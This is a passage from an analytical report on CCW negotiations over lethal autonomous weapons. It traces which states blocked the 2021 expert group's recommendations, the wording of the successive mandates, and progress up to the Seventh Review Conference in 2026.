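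Pecsteen's summary is easily confused with Gjorgjinski's, issued in April 2021 on the previous year's session. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) describes the April document, although its opening statement that the "2020–2021" group has concluded its work could suggest the December one. Gjorgjinski's summary contained possible elements for consensus recommendations, including that commanders or operators should exercise judgement over the context in which they use a weapon. It also set out four policy options much like those in the December report, so the range of options had hardly changed, although support for a treaty had grown and the ICRC had called for binding rules.

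### Who blocked the text

Stop Killer Robots wrote on 9 December that a small group of states, including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, had used the consensus rule to block "any progress towards regulation". Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of other delegations, "India and Cuba in particular", which opposed most elements of the draft. Bruun blames the inflexibility of "some delegations" and names only Russia, which many others saw as a significant obstacle. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States, but for a different event, the Review Conference's failure to open treaty negotiations.

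The table shows the two main lists alongside the objections Bruun reports and the number of times each state spoke on 8 December, counted from Reaching Critical Will's list.

| State | Named by Stop Killer Robots | Named by Boulanin | Objections to the two-step plan | Interventions, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Both steps | 15 |
| India | Yes | Yes | Both steps | 8 |
| United States | Yes | No | Declaration as drafted; the word "instrument" | 7 |
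| United Kingdom | Yes | No | None named | 10 |
| Cuba | No | Yes | None named | 7 |
| Turkey | No | No | Declaration as drafted | 0 |

The number of interventions and the time spent speaking are both weak evidence of who blocked the text, because a delegation may speak in order to rescue it. Panama, which wanted a treaty, spoke six times that day. For the afternoon of 3 December, the UN Office at Geneva's *2021 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE)* (2021) logs a single Russian intervention of 17 and a half minutes, by far the longest. Cuba and Switzerland each spoke for about ten minutes in all, though nobody accuses Switzerland of blocking anything. India spoke for less than five.

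Cuba's position probably explains much of the difference between the lists. Bruun counts Cuba among the states that recommended a treaty, but Boulanin says it opposed most of the draft. A state can do both, for example if it finds the wording legally careless, as Cuba did with the term "human responsibility". A campaign that judged states by their attitude to regulation would probably leave Cuba off its list and include the United Kingdom, which opposed a treaty.

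There is little evidence that the British blocked this particular report. They made three of the ten interventions on the procedural report, but the list does not show what they wanted, and Bruun does not name them among the objectors to either step. The evidence against the United States is stronger, since it objected to the declaration as drafted and to a key word in the mandate. InDepthNews' *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* suggests that other opponents stayed silent at the Review Conference and perhaps let Russia do the "dirty work". On 8 December, by contrast, the Americans, British and Indians all spoke repeatedly.

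Russia bears the most responsibility, because it rejected the whole plan and one objection was enough to block it. India comes next, as the only other state that is on both lists and opposed both steps. But even if Russia had given way, Pecsteen's draft would not have passed unchanged, because India, Turkey and the United States would still have wanted a declaration closer to the guiding principles, and the United States would still have wanted a mandate that did not point towards a treaty.

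## The Sixth Review Conference: what was agreed and why it was not a mandate to negotiate

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021 under Yann Hwang, France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. It had to settle the expert group's future without a recommendation from the group. The states agreed to continue the talks for another year, but not to negotiate a treaty. The group's mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

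### Five days in Geneva

Pecsteen presented the group's report on Monday 13 December. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists Russia as the first to respond, followed by the Non-Aligned Movement, the Group of 13, India, Nigeria and the Philippines. Belgium made no national statement in the general debate.

Campaigners gave Hwang a petition with more than 17,000 signatures that called for treaty negotiations. In its statement to the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States for the group's failure the week before. It also warned against merely renewing the old mandate with no more than two weeks of meetings.

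Main Committee II, one of two main committees at the conference, handled the mandate. Pecsteen spoke there on Tuesday, between the statements by the United States and Russia. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists a draft committee report for that day and revisions for Thursday and Friday. Delegations worked out the mandate in closed consultations, so the public record does not show who proposed or removed particular words.

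The compromise text was ready by Thursday afternoon and contained no negotiating mandate. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reports that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text's lack of ambition, though all thanked the committee's chair. Austria was not convinced that something was better than nothing and warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion. Palestine said that delay would buy time for weapons developers. The United States answered that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateralism meant continuing to work until states reached consensus.

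On Friday the conference still had to decide how long the group would meet. Most delegations wanted 15 or 20 days, as Bruun reports, but Russia would accept no more than ten. The United States asked for two extra days, and Russia dismissed its reasons as "artificial". Spain argued that if every delegation but one could accept more days, consensus should mean following the rest. Germany supported Spain. Acheson, writing for InDepthNews, describes Russia as alone against everyone else in that discussion, but adds that Cuba supported it. The conference settled on ten days.

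### The wording of the mandate

The UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the mandate in full. The group was first to "consider proposals", as it had done for years. It was also to "elaborate", a stronger term because diplomats use it for drafting a text as well as for discussing one in more detail. The 2019 mandate had been to consider, clarify and "possibly" develop aspects of the normative and operational framework.

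The group was to elaborate "possible measures", a term broad enough for a protocol, a code of conduct or a list of good practices. Pecsteen's draft had named an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems" as the goal. On 8 December the group had removed that phrase and his proposed political declaration, and the conference did not restore them.

Treaty supporters did gain one phrase in the mandate, under which the group was to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention", all of which are legally binding. But the next words, "and other options", gave opponents of a treaty just as much support. The mandate also kept the 2019 phrase "normative and operational framework" and listed international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" as guides for the work.

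A small wording change may have affected the status of Pecsteen's summary. In Thursday's draft, the group was to build on recommendations and conclusions "contained in the reports of" the group. The final version replaced that phrase with "of". The summary was annexed to the group's 2021 report, but the group had not endorsed it, so the final wording excludes it more clearly. Nobody has publicly explained the change, but Acheson reports that Russia objected that week even to mentioning the summary.

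Boulanin considers the mandate mainly a renewal of the previous one with minor adjustments. Arms Control Today cites experts who thought it did not provide for substantive work on a binding measure. That is a little too strong, because eleven states submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol under it in 2022. The group could discuss the draft but had no duty to negotiate on it, and any one state could keep any part of the draft out of the group's report.

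The group was given ten days of meetings for 2022, half of what it had in 2021 but not low by earlier standards. The bigger change was that the mandate covered only one year, so states would have to argue over its renewal in November 2022. The conference also specified that the group would meet in person, which suited Russia after the disputes over online sessions.

### The joint statement on consensus

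In the closing session, Switzerland read out a joint statement by 16 states, eleven from Europe (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) and five from elsewhere (Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa). They said states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom", and only after trying everything else. A footnote in Bruun's chapter dates the statement to 8 December, but Reaching Critical Will and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons* list it under 17 December.

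Boulanin reads the statement as condemning Russia without naming it. The signatories did not all want a treaty. Only six of them are among the 40 countries that Human Rights Watch (2021) listed that week as calling for new law, and Belgium is not one of them. The signatories all complained about how some states had used the consensus rule, but they did not ask to abolish it. Brazil, Chile and Mexico went further in a separate statement. They argued that decisions should not be subject to a veto and indicated that they would consider a treaty process outside the CCW.

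### Why states did not open negotiations

Campaigners blamed a minority that used the consensus rule as a veto. Human Rights Watch held India, Israel, Russia and the United States primarily responsible. The rule gave these states the power to stop negotiations, and Russia used it repeatedly that week. According to Acheson, Russian objections also removed a reference to the harm caused by cluster munitions, three days of talks on anti-vehicle and similar mines, and informal consultations on incendiary weapons. Those objections concerned other weapons, which suggests a wider reluctance to let the CCW take on new work.

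The size of the majority is less certain than the campaigners' language suggests. The 40 countries on Human Rights Watch's list amounted to about a third of the treaty's 125 parties. They included Nigeria, which had signed the convention but not joined it, and China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch adds that dozens more had supported new law through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states* put the total at 68. A majority probably did want a treaty, but many of those countries had said so only through a bloc.

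Russia's defenders denied that it was isolated. In *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots* (2021), Elena Panina, director of the Russian think tank RUSSTRAT, wrote that countries including Australia, Israel and the United States held the same position but stated it less clearly. She also argued that new protocols would be worthless if other states pushed them through without Russia and a dozen other powers. This is a serious argument for consensus, since a ban that the main developers ignore would have limited effect. But it does not help to explain why Russia opposed holding twelve days of talks instead of ten when it said it wanted the talks to continue.

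The veto was effective because states disagreed about whether existing law is sufficient. The United States wanted to spend two years on its code of conduct, so it would have opposed a treaty mandate even if Russia had dropped its objections. Panina considered existing law adequate and the proposed bans too vague. One of her examples, an unmanned vehicle packed with explosives and sent towards a crowd, is weak because the person who sends the vehicle has chosen the target. Her harder case was an autonomous mine-clearing drone that might accidentally kill someone. Treaty supporters would need a definition that deals with such machines, but they could write one during negotiations.

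The disagreement persisted under the new mandate. Boulanin sorts the ten proposals submitted in 2022 into those that assume humanitarian law is sufficient, including the British, Russian and American-led papers, and those that assume it is not. This division explains the refusal to negotiate a treaty better than it explains why the group adopted so little else. Switzerland did not support a treaty in 2021 but wanted more than a political declaration, and even the United States wanted more meeting time than Russia would allow.

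Pecsteen's drafting can account for some of the objections in December 2021, but probably not for the outcome. India, Turkey and the United States had objected that the proposed declaration contained language the group had never agreed, and a more cautious text might have left the conference with some agreed conclusions to work from. But Pecsteen's recommendations were already gone when the conference opened, and the committee's chair, whose work delegations praised, could not obtain a negotiating mandate either. Stronger evidence comes from the next year, when Pecsteen's Brazilian successor, Flávio Soares Damico, built a draft around what the states' proposals had in common and the group still removed most of it.

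Procedural disputes had also taken up the group's time, and letters listed by Reaching Critical Will show that meeting arrangements were still unsettled in June 2021. The delays left little time between the group's last session and the Review Conference. But the group still had its full 20 days in 2021, and the wording of the mandate was ready a day before the conference ended. More time might have led to a better report, but there is little sign that it would have changed Russian or American views on a treaty.

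Procedural disputes did more damage in 2022. The March session opened less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia asked for a postponement, complaining among other things that sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegations spent two of the five days on whether and how to meet, and Damico then made the session informal. In July, Russia repeatedly raised points about the rules and the participation of civil society, sometimes with support from Cuba and India. Boulanin thinks these interventions eventually undermined the adoption of substantive conclusions.

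### From 2022 to the Seventh Review Conference

The two-tier approach gained support in 2022 despite these disputes. China and a group of European states including France and Germany each proposed a version of it. American delegates acknowledged that it was not necessarily incompatible with their own proposal for good practices. Belgium and 22 other states put forward a working paper that, according to Boulanin, expressly called for a legally binding instrument.

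Little of this reached the group's report. In 2021 the group had listed four options, from a treaty to no further legal measures. In 2022 it added a fifth, "an option that prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law). This put the two-tier approach into an agreed text, but only as one of several ideas that delegations had discussed. For future work, the group recommended only that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

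The annual meeting that November agreed dates for 2023. Reaching Critical Will's *Procedural tyranny continues at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2022) complained that a single delegation had again overridden the rest and that the CCW was becoming a "one-state forum".

A year later the High Contracting Parties brought back the word "instrument", deciding that the group should formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN, 2025). The Dutch representative to the Conference on Disarmament called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Treaty supporters could treat the elements as the beginnings of a protocol, while the United States had the assurance about legal form that it had found missing from Pecsteen's draft. The group also had until the end of 2026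 to report, instead of a single year.

| Date | Task for the group | Legal form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 mandate | Consider, clarify and possibly develop aspects of the framework | Open |
| Pecsteen's draft, November 2021 | Work towards an "instrument" | Open |
| Sixth Review Conference, December 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Open |
| Annual meeting, November 2023 | Formulate "elements of an instrument" | Expressly open |
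| Seventh Review Conference, November 2026 | Draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 | Open; the group is to make a recommendation |

From 2024 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised after successive rounds of discussion. In March 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), the text still used both "judgment" and "control" for the human role. In den Bosch still found consensus difficult to secure, even on non-binding elements. He expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument.

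More states were now ready to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 a year later, including 70 of the 128 High Contracting Parties. This was much firmer evidence than the 2021 totals because it showed that a majority of the parties supported a particular text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as In den Bosch told the Preparatory Committee (UN transcript, 2026).

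The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ended early on 21 November after a night of negotiation. Nearly 100 countries supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the weapons. Belgium was in the group of seven states that led the push for a binding protocol.

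The conference extended the group's work to 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry described a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument" on the use of these weapons. After drafting the text, the group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The ministry called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The ministry has a point, because in 2021 states had not even agreed to draft an instrument, but it may not be impartial, since its own ambassador chaired the conference. The mandate resembles the second step of Pecsteen's plan, which also referred to an instrument without settling whether it would be binding.
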